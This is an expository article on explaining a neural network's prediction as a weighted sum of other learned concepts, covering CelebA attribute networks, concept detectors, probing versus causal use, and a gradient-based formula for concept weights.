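# Explaining a Neural Network's Prediction Through Other Concepts It Has Learned

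## What it means to explain one prediction through other concepts

Concept-based explanation methods account for a neural network's output in terms of concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "beak", "striped" or "wearing glasses". Some of these methods use other concepts that the network has already learned to detect, and split a single output into the amounts that each concept adds or subtracts.

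CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, has labels for 40 attributes, including "bald", "goatee", "eyeglasses", "smiling" and "young". Researchers commonly treat each attribute as a separate yes-or-no task, as *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022) does, so one network can have 40 outputs. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2019), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained such a network and explained its score for "attractive" through the other 39 attributes. For one photograph, the main reasons were that the picture was not blurry and that the face was young, not chubby and without grey hair. The explanation is about the network's score, not about whether the person is attractive.

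### Scores, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines numbers from the previous layer, using coefficients learned in training, and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every image, while the coefficients stay the same. In the face network, Chen and colleagues worked with 4,096 activations from a late layer, from which the network computes "attractive" and every other attribute. Activations that the network uses to compute both the output under study and a concept are called shared features.

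The last layer produces one raw score per output, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities. When a network must choose one class out of many, that step is usually the softmax, which gives class $c$ with raw score $S_c$ the probability $e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Explanations mostly use the raw score, here called the target score, since a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fell (*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013). For example, if two classes have scores 4 and 3, the first has a probability of 0.73. If the second score drops to 1, the first class's probability rises to 0.95, though the evidence for it is unchanged. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), maps of the influential pixels for similar classes, such as dog breeds, look much alike when computed from the raw scores but rather different when computed from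 the probabilities.

Each CelebA attribute's score goes through its own S-shaped function, so its probability does not depend on the other attributes' scores. The raw score is still a better target than the probability, because contributions have to add up. Adding 2 points to a score of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but adding 2 points to a score of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998.

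The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each number it depends on changes slightly. For example, if raising one activation by 0.01 raises the "attractive" score by 0.03, the entry for that activation is 3. A concept detector is any function that returns how strongly a concept is present, such as the network's own "eyeglasses" output.

### Why a heatmap is not enough

The most familiar explanations of image networks are heatmaps, also called saliency maps. A typical heatmap uses the gradient of the target score with respect to each pixel to colour the pixels that the score is most sensitive to. It shows where these pixels are, but not what property the network detected there.

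Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate what a heatmap leaves out with three faces that a network sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The heatmap highlights the eyes in all three. After examining which internal units mattered and example images for those units, they attributed the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows, and the oldest to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. These descriptions involve some guesswork because they come from people interpreting the example images. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the heatmap highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered. Heatmaps for almost any bird highlight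 the head or upper body. When Achtibat and colleagues scored the units separately, they found that the dotted texture of the plumage was most relevant.

Heatmaps for different answers can also look alike. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with one heatmap for "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map might well find it convincing.

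Some evidence suggests that heatmaps mislead people in practice. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an earlier study in which 50 people had to work out which of two image classifiers relied on the pictured object and which on a caption printed in the image. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, which is about chance. With concept scores, they were almost always right. The comparison slightly favors concept scores, because they were already phrased in the terms of the question. Still, the heatmaps did contain the relevant region, and people could not use it to tell the classifiers apart.

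These demonstrations used image classifiers from before 2025, but recent papers make the same complaint. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) address the difficulty of linking pixels to meaningful concepts with maps that show where each concept appears and how it contributes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that different heatmap methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They recommend these methods for triage and debugging, but consider them insufficient when someone needs an account of the internal computation.

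### The additive form

An explanation through concepts replaces the map with a sum. Write $\hat{y}$ for the target score and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the scores that the concept detectors return on the same input. Then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i y_i + b + r.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of concept $i$, which is how much the target score changes, according to the explanation, per unit of that concept's score. The product $\alpha_i y_i$ is the concept's contribution. The bias $b$ is a constant, and the residual $r$ is whatever the chosen concepts don't account for.

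A concept's absence can raise the score if the concept has a negative weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "goatee" score is −2 because the network detects no goatee, and that the weight of "goatee" for "attractive" is −0.3. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of +0.6. If "young" scores 1.5 with a weight of 0.8, it contributes +1.2. With a bias of 0.1, the sum is 1.9. If the network's actual score for "attractive" is 2.2, the residual is 0.3.

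The weight and the concept score are different quantities. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) estimate them from two separate directions in a layer's activations. They use one direction to measure how much of a concept is present and the other to measure how the prediction changes with that amount. They need both to compute the concept's contribution. For example, glasses can be obvious in an image of a face but contribute nothing to the prediction if their weight is zero.

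The weights may also differ from one image to the next. Chen and colleagues train a second network, an additive explainer, that takes the input and returns its weights. In their example, a bird classifier relies mostly on the head when the bird is standing and gives the wing more weight when it is flying. Because the weights vary with the input, the formula is a sum but not a linear model of the network. For a single face, the explainer must choose 39 weights to match one target score. Infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, so it needs some further constraint to pick a sensible one.

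A long list of concepts can still leave a large residual. Yeh and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the output depends only on whether an odd number of $m$ independent on-off features are on. Someone who knows all but one of the features can predict the output no better than by guessing.

### Where the detectors come from

In the face example, the concepts are other outputs of the same network. The detectors therefore need no extra training, and their accuracy is easy to check on labelled photographs, but explanations can use only the concepts the network was trained to output.

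In the usual layout, the network computes the "attractive" and "young" outputs from shared features, and the "attractive" output does not take the "young" output as an input. *Attributes for Improved Attributes* (2016) instead describes a network with a small additional network on top, which receives all the attribute scores and uses them to revise each one, so that "heavy makeup" can directly affect "wearing lipstick". Without such a connection, explaining one output by another is a claim about how the two scores move together when the shared features change.

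The concepts can instead be units inside the network, upstream of the target score. For their experiments on animals, Chen and colleagues used networks whose training had pushed each filter in a late layer to respond to a single body part. A filter is a unit that applies the same test at every position in the image. A person then looked at what activated each filter and labeled it "head" or "torso". These units have a clear advantage over parallel outputs because the target score depends on them. But Chen and colleagues warn that an ordinary filter usually responds to a mixture of concepts, and the special training did not produce clean filters in residual networks, a widely used design with connections that skip layers. Later methods, which Barez and colleagues survey, search the activations for concepts without a fixed list of names.

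The remaining option is to train a concept detector after the network itself has been trained. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes running examples of a concept through the finished network, recording the activations of one layer, and training a small classifier on them. Such a classifier is often called a probe, and a linear probe that separates examples of the concept from other examples yields a concept activation vector. The method works at any layer and for any concept for which someone can collect examples. However, Lee and colleagues caution that because the probe is trained separately from the network, it may detect only a correlation between the activations and the concept that the network never relies on.

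### One input or a whole class

An explanation can cover a single input, such as why one face scored high on "young", or what the network has learned in general, such as what it relies on for "young". Achtibat and colleagues call the first kind local and the second global, and they argue that each is incomplete alone. A list of everything the network can detect does not show which of those things mattered for a particular face.

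The additive form can describe a class or explain a single image. If the weights are fixed, the list of $\alpha_i$ describes the class, and multiplying the weights by one image's concept scores explains that image. Doumanoglou and colleagues build their contributions this way, from a class-wide coefficient and a local measurement of the concept. If the weights vary by image, as in Chen and colleagues' explainer, describing the class requires averaging over many images. The average can hide the variation that the flexible weights were meant to capture, such as the difference between standing and flying birds.

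### Which concepts can explain which

Chen and colleagues explained only the face attributes "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young". They chose these because they class them as global attributes of the face, and local concepts can describe global ones but not the reverse. For example, grey hair and a double chin are good evidence of whether a face looks young, but knowing that a face looks young is little help in predicting whether the person wears a necktie.

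This seems sound as a rule of thumb, and *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017), which also uses CelebA, makes a similar distinction by handling holistic and local attributes in separate parts of its network. However, the rule is about choosing targets, and the concept list doesn't follow it. "Young" is a global attribute, yet it appears among the reasons for "attractive". The formula also allows "necktie" on the left and "young" on the right, which would probably leave a large residual or produce weights that reflect which attributes tend to occur together in photographs of celebrities.

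### Presence, encoding and use

When an explanation lists "eyeglasses" as a reason, readers can easily confuse three claims: that the face has glasses, that the network's activations carry information about glasses, and that this information affects the score.

Whether a concept is present is a fact about the input, and the activations may not match it. A detector can be wrong, and the sum uses its score regardless. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), following criteria Harding set out in 2023, counts activations as a representation of a property only if error is possible. Activations can also carry information about a property that is not visible in the input. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), a linear classifier could still recover an object's usual colour from the activations after all colour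 was removed from the images.

For the other two claims, *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) offers formal definitions. Activations $\phi$ encode a property $M$ if the mutual information $I(\phi; M)$, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, exceeds some positive threshold. Decodability is narrower, since it depends on the kind of classifier doing the reading: a nonlinear classifier may recover a property that a linear one misses. The network uses $M$ if its output distribution changes under intervention,

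$$P(f \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f \mid do(M = m_2)),$$

where $do(M = m)$ means setting $M$ to $m$ from outside instead of waiting for inputs that happen to have that value. Decodability does not imply use. Let the activations carry both $M$ and an unrelated $Z$, and let the classifier depend on $Z$ alone. A probe then reads $M$ perfectly, and changing $M$ does nothing.

In real networks too, a probe can read information from the activations that the prediction doesn't depend on. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an early language model. A linear probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing every direction that let a linear probe do this barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information, which a probe could read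 with 90% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy to 12%. Erasing equally many random directions cut it only to 56%, so the number of directions erased doesn't explain the whole drop. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. If so, the result would show only that BERT doesn't use this information at the layer tested.

In newer models, too, researchers can read a concept from the activations even when editing it does not change the prediction. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether they could read an organism's category from a model's activations, and whether editing the activations would change the category the model predicted. For Qwen3 14B, reading succeeded 80% of the time and editing 12%. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. A failed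 edit does not prove that the model doesn't use the category, since it may do so through a direction the method did not find.

A network's answer can also depend on activations that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes and swapped activations between images with different counts. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at one object's position could change the answer from 1 to 2, though probes recovered the count from those activations only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from that position's activations with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them had no effect on the answer.

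In an additive explanation, a concept's contribution is supposed to mean that the network used that concept, but closely matching the target score does not establish this. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without race as an input. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately using race, but it would be wrong about how the first model made them. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that concept methods in general typically establish only correlations unless researchers combine them with interventions, such as removing the components associated with a concept.

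## Choosing the concepts and obtaining a detector for each

Every concept in an additive explanation needs a detector. In practice, researchers have mostly chosen concepts for which they could easily get detectors, which are those that someone had already labelled.

### Outputs the network already has

The face network's 39 other outputs can serve as detectors without further labeling only because CelebA already came with labels, about 8 million yes-or-no answers. CelebA has no label for wrinkles, so an explanation of "young" cannot include them, although Achtibat and colleagues found that wrinkles mattered when another network judged a face to be over 60. To add wrinkles, someone would have to label photographs for them and train a new detector.

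### Filters trained to respond to one part

Object classifiers usually have no output for parts such as "head" or "leg". In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) obtained part detectors without part labels by giving each filter its own loss, a penalty minimized during training. This loss is low when the filter responds at a single place on images of one category and does not respond to any other images.

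A filter's output on one image is an $n \times n$ grid of activations, called a feature map. Zhang and colleagues compare it with $n^2 + 1$ templates of the same size. Most of the templates describe a part at one particular position $\mu$, with entries

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\ -1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive constant and the distance counts horizontal plus vertical steps. With their setting of $\beta = 4$, the entry is $\tau$ at the position itself, zero a quarter of the grid's width away, and $-\tau$ from half the width onwards. The one remaining template, for images of other categories, is $-\tau$ everywhere. A feature map $x$ fits a template $T$ well if $\sum_{ij} x_{ij} t_{ij}$ is large, and the probability $p(x \mid T)$ grows exponentially with this sum. The loss for filter $f$ is the negative mutual information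 between feature maps and templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}.$$

Training therefore pushes the filter towards feature maps that clearly show which template applies. The template is ambiguous if the filter fires on both cats and cows, because the feature map then doesn't show whether the image belongs to the filter's category. It is also ambiguous if the filter fires on both a cat's head and its leg, because two positions fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss splits into a constant and two entropy terms, one for each kind of ambiguity.

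The method assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. The loss does not use part names, so a person still has to name the part each filter detects. If training has worked, the filter responds to the same part in every image, and naming it once is enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on six kinds of animal, measuring how often a filter's active region matched its best-fitting part. The average rose from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, but only from 0.26 to 0.39 in the smaller VGG-S. The parts were coarse, with a bird divided into head, torso, legs and tail. When VGG-16 was trained to distinguish one animal from everything else, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4%, more than tripling the error rate, but when it was trained to distinguish all six animals from each other, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%. *Interpretable CNNs for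 Object Classification* (2019) turns the method into a general-purpose layer, still for object parts only. The larger drawback is that the network needs retraining, so the method cannot explain a network that is already in use.

### Classifiers trained on labelled images

A small classifier trained on a finished network's activations avoids that problem, but it needs images in which people have marked the concept. These images usually come from Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five earlier datasets for *Network Dissection* (2017). Broden has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

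In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained 660 detectors on it. They kept the object and part concepts with at least 10 images each, about 30,000 images in all. They then recorded the activations of the network's last convolutional layer, which has one activation vector for each cell of a coarse grid over the image. They shrank the pixel labels to the same grid, so each cell had a list of the concepts in it. Because one cell can contain several concepts, they trained a separate logistic classifier for each concept $c$. Each classifier computes the probability that a cell with activation vector $a$ contains $c$ as $\text{sigmoid}(w_c^\top a + b_c)$.

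Any given concept is absent from most cells, so a classifier that always predicted "absent" would be right nearly all the time. Zhou and colleagues fixed the ratio at 20 negative examples for each positive one and chose the negatives by hard negative mining, which means training the classifier, finding negatives that it wrongly scores high, adding them to the training set and training again. They did this five times. For "sofa", the hard negatives would be things like armchairs, which are more useful for training than patches of sky.

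The detectors were scored by mean average precision. For one concept, average precision is 1 if every true example scores higher than every false one, and it drops as false examples move up the ranking. The mean over all 660 concepts was 0.625 with activations from AlexNet (a network from 2012), 0.691 with VGG16, 0.784 with ResNet18 and 0.804 with ResNet50. All four networks had learned to classify scenes. The labels and the procedure were the same for each network, so the better scores must come from the activations. Many individual detectors can still be poor even when the mean is high.

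Almost all of the work in obtaining a detector is in the labelling, and the rest takes little computing time. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, needed less than 15 minutes on one graphics card to extract activations and less than two minutes on an ordinary processor for each linear model.

### Whether one unit is enough

Nobody would need to train a classifier if the network already had a unit for the concept. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to look for such units. For each unit $k$, they find the regions where its activation is in its top 0.5% across Broden, enlarge them to the size of the image, and compare this mask $M_k$ with the pixels $L_c$ labelled with concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

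$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters could confirm a meaning for 194 of the 256 units. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these units, and a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human-written labels.

To test whether individual units are special, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units with random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Training had therefore aligned some units with concepts, although it did not need to, because a network built on the mixtures could produce exactly the same outputs.

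The overlap threshold of 0.04 is a weak test of whether a unit matches a concept. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold is surprisingly low, that even the best examples shown overlap by only about 30%, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The scores are low partly because a unit's mask covers only its top 0.5% of activations. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, even a unit that fires nowhere else can score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues reply that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged, which supports using the method to compare networks but not trusting a single unit as a detector.

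Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single filters with combinations on the same Broden concepts. For each concept, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer. On average, the combination beat the best single filter at marking the concept's pixels and at telling whether an image contained it. For some colours it was up to four times better. To find out how many filters a concept needs, they also retrained the detectors with only the most heavily weighted ones. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, detectors that told whether an image contained a concept stopped improving at about 15 filters for whole scenes and at up to 50 for most other kinds of concept. For marking pixels, 8 filters were enough for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many filters helped to detect several different concepts.

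### The neuron debate of 2026

Results like these encouraged researchers to look for concepts in combinations of units instead of single units, including in dictionaries of directions learned without labels. In 2026 several groups returned to single units, this time mostly in language models, where "neuron" means a hidden unit in a feed-forward block.

In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, which can have different meanings. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages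 and to steam engines. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image network that had done much to convince the field that single neurons respond to unrelated things, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after retraining.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, the kind of easy negatives that Zhou and colleagues replaced. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

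A month after Cammarata's essay, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That finding concerns what a neuron adds to the output, but a detector depends on what makes the neuron fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. It contributes one concept, but using it to detect the Gospels would produce false positives on text about the tool.

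A neuron that responds to only one concept can also miss many cases of it. Cammarata observes that when a network has more capacity, a single neuron for cars gives way to many neurons for specific kinds of car. A detector for "car" would then have to combine them, much as Fong and Vedaldi's detectors combined filters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that analyses using neurons can be as compact as those using the entries of a learned dictionary, but they still needed 100 to 200 neurons to account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject.

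How well these findings hold in larger models is still disputed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict text almost as well as before. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22%, but the number rose from 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons cover everything the model is doing at that token, so the count doesn't measure how many a single concept needs, and the 90% figure itself has yet to be tested.

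*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has the most useful comparison for someone who only needs a detector. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore probably the better choice when labels are available, and a neuron seems reasonable otherwise.

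### How the labelled images change the explanation

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two different sets of labelled images. The sets were two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). In the simplest experiment, they fitted a sparse linear model that predicts the network's answer from the concepts people had marked in each image. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

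The other detectors were no more stable. Network Dissection gave very different labels to about half of the 123 units that passed its threshold on both datasets. It labelled one unit "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Very few of the relabelled units passed the threshold for both labels, so units with two real meanings explain little of the disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A detector can therefore be accurate on one set of images and still measure something different from another detector with the same name.

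### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can detect beds at least as well as bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers for concepts on ResNet18 activations and scoring them by normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. For each of ten random scene classes, they then examined the five concepts that Zhou and colleagues' method weighted most. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

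These percentages are not comparable with the 0.784 that Zhou and colleagues reported for ResNet18, because the normalised measure is calculated as if only one image in 365 contained each concept, and the classifiers judged whole images instead of grid cells. The comparison between concepts and classes is also uneven, because a whole network was trained for the scene classes on over a million images, while some concepts had little more than ten positive examples. A low score for toilets may therefore be due to too few labels rather than the network's failure to detect them. Either way, the available detector is poor, and an explanation that relies on it is hard to trust.

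### How many concepts a reader can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people online to work with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants looked at a photograph, marked which of the listed concepts were in it, and guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts correctly spotted | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
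|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and did not improve the guesses, and even the short list did little better than example images. After seeing how often lists of 4 to 64 concepts were correct, 28% of participants preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32, but their results better support 8 or 16, since people already missed more concepts at 16 than at 8. The task was harder than reading a finished explanation, in which the detectors fill in the concept scores, but a reader who checks those scores against the photograph has to do much the same work.

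### Rules for choosing a list

The candidate concepts should include anything that might drive the score, even things the network ought to ignore, such as a caption or a background. If a concept has no label, its influence will be left in the residual or attributed to another concept that tends to occur with it. Labeling should therefore start with the candidates that existing datasets lack.

The labelled images should resemble the images the network was trained on. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues replace the network's last layer with a new one, train it on the labelled images to reproduce the original predictions, and measure how often it succeeds. The new layer can use all of the activations, so they treat its accuracy as an upper limit for any explanation built from named concepts on those images. For the scene network, the new layer matched 63.7% of predictions with Pascal and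 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier tested on images from its own dataset, it matched 89.3%.

Each detector then needs testing on images it was not trained on, including difficult negatives. Ramaswamy and colleagues would drop any concept that is harder to detect than the class it is meant to explain. Some concepts have few examples, so it makes sense to collect more labels before dropping one that seems important. Training the detector again on a second dataset is also worthwhile if possible, because agreement between the two is stronger evidence than a high score on either.

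Only the list shown to the reader has to be short, so the pool of candidate concepts can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues start from 660 concepts and select a few for each class, and the sparse linear models in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study can be tuned to keep 4, 8 or 16. A shorter list usually leaves more of the score unexplained, and this residual should appear next to the concepts.

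## Why shared features let one concept explain another

Besides a list of concepts and a detector for each, the additive explanation needs a weight for each concept. A face network computes its "attractive" and "grey hair" outputs from the same activations, so a change in those activations usually changes both scores. Comparing the two changes gives the weight of "grey hair" in the explanation of "attractive", even though the "attractive" output doesn't take the "grey hair" output as an input.

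### Deriving the weight

Write $t$ for the target score, $c$ for one concept's score and $x$ for the list of shared features. After a small change $\Delta x$, the gradients $\nabla t$ and $\nabla c$ give the approximate change in each score:

$$\Delta t \approx \nabla t \cdot \Delta x, \qquad \Delta c \approx \nabla c \cdot \Delta x,$$

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

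In 2019 Chen and colleagues chose the change that raises the concept's score fastest, which is a small step along its own gradient, $\Delta x = \varepsilon \nabla c$. The concept's score then rises by $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla c \rVert^2$, where $\lVert \nabla c \rVert$ is the length of the gradient, and the target score changes by $\varepsilon (\nabla t \cdot \nabla c)$. Dividing the second change by the first gives the weight:

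$$w = \frac{\nabla t \cdot \nabla c}{\lVert \nabla c \rVert^2}.$$

The step size cancels, so $w$ is the change in the target score per unit change in the concept's score. Chen and colleagues call $w$ a rough estimate and use it to guide their explainer's early training, not as the final weight.

The shared features come from VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Two more layers separate these features from the scores, so the gradients, and therefore the weights, differ from one photograph to the next. If $x$ were the input to the last layer instead, each score would be a fixed weighted sum of the features. The weights would be the same for every photograph, and the approximation would be exact for steps of any size.

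Researchers still use the same kind of step, now often to change a model's behaviour. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) moves a language model's activations along the gradient of a concept score, with a penalty for moving them far from their original values.

### An example with two features

Suppose there are only two shared features and the target's gradient is $\nabla t = (2, 1)$. Three concepts with different gradients get these weights:

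| Concept's gradient | $\nabla t \cdot \nabla c$ | $\lVert \nabla c \rVert^2$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The concept with gradient (0, 2) depends only on the second feature, and its score rises by 2 when that feature rises by 1. Raising its score by 1 therefore means raising the feature by 0.5, which adds 0.5 to the target. The concept with gradient (1, −2) depends on both features that the target uses, but it gets no weight because a step along its gradient raises the target through the first feature and lowers it by the same amount through the second.

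A concept can also be one of the shared features. Its gradient is then (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its weight is the matching entry of the target's gradient. If the concept's score is a filter's total activation over all positions in the image, the weight is the target's gradient averaged over those positions. Chen and colleagues use this estimate, up to a constant factor, for their body-part filters.

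### From a weight to a contribution

A concept's contribution on an image is its weight times its score on that image. In the example, let the target score be $t = 2x_1 + x_2$ and both features equal 1, so $t = 3$. The concepts with gradients (1, 1) and (0, 2) both score 2, but the first contributes 3 and the second contributes 1. The last concept scores −1 and contributes nothing.

These contributions add up to 4, not 3. The two concepts with nonzero weights both depend on the second feature, and each weight is calculated without accounting for the other concept, so the sum counts part of that feature's effect twice. Weights calculated one at a time therefore can't be used in the additive form without a further step, such as training an explainer to match the total or calculating all the weights jointly.

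Changing the units of a concept's score does not affect its contribution, because if a detector's scores double, the weight halves. The choice of zero point does affect it, since adding a constant to every score leaves the weight unchanged. For a yes-or-no output, a score of zero normally means that the network gives the concept a probability of 50%.

Multiplying the weight by the whole score also assumes that the slope stays constant down to zero. Suppose $t = c^2$ and the concept scores 3. The weight is then 6 and the contribution is 18, but the target score is 9.

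### The same formula from the chain rule

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, reached the same formula by asking for the derivative of the prediction with respect to the concept. If $x$ is a single number, the chain rule gives it directly:

$$\frac{dt}{dc} = \frac{dt}{dx} \cdot \frac{dx}{dc} = \frac{dt/dx}{dc/dx},$$

provided that $dc/dx$ is not zero. With as many concepts as features, the same argument works with a matrix inverse, as long as the inverse exists. Usually, though, there are thousands of features and one concept, and the concept's score does not determine the features. Bai and colleagues then use the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation that exists for every matrix. For a single concept the pseudo-inverse of the gradient is $\nabla c / \lVert \nabla c \rVert^2$, and its dot product with $\nabla t$ is exactly the weight from 2019.

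Their theorem describes what the pseudo-inverse leaves out. Take any smooth rule $h$ that turns a concept score into a set of features with that score, so that $c(h(s)) = s$ for each score $s$. Differentiating both sides gives $\nabla c \cdot h'(s) = 1$, and the solutions all have the form

$$h'(s) = \frac{\nabla c}{\lVert \nabla c \rVert^2} + g_\perp,$$

where $g_\perp$ is any vector perpendicular to $\nabla c$. A small perpendicular change leaves the concept's score as it was, so any amount of it is allowed. Bai and colleagues give the example of changing the colour in an image: one can change only the colour, or change the colour and the shape together.

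The concept's weight can take any value, depending on the perpendicular part $g_\perp$. In the two-feature example, changing the features by (0.5, 0.5) raises the concept with gradient (1, 1) by one unit and the target by 1.5. Changing them by (1, 0) also raises the concept by one unit but raises the target by 2, while changing them by (−1, 2) raises the concept by one unit and leaves the target unchanged. Bai and colleagues set $g_\perp$ to zero, which gives the smallest change and the one best aligned with the concept's gradient. This is a sensible convention, but the theorem doesn't show that real images change in this way when the concept appears.

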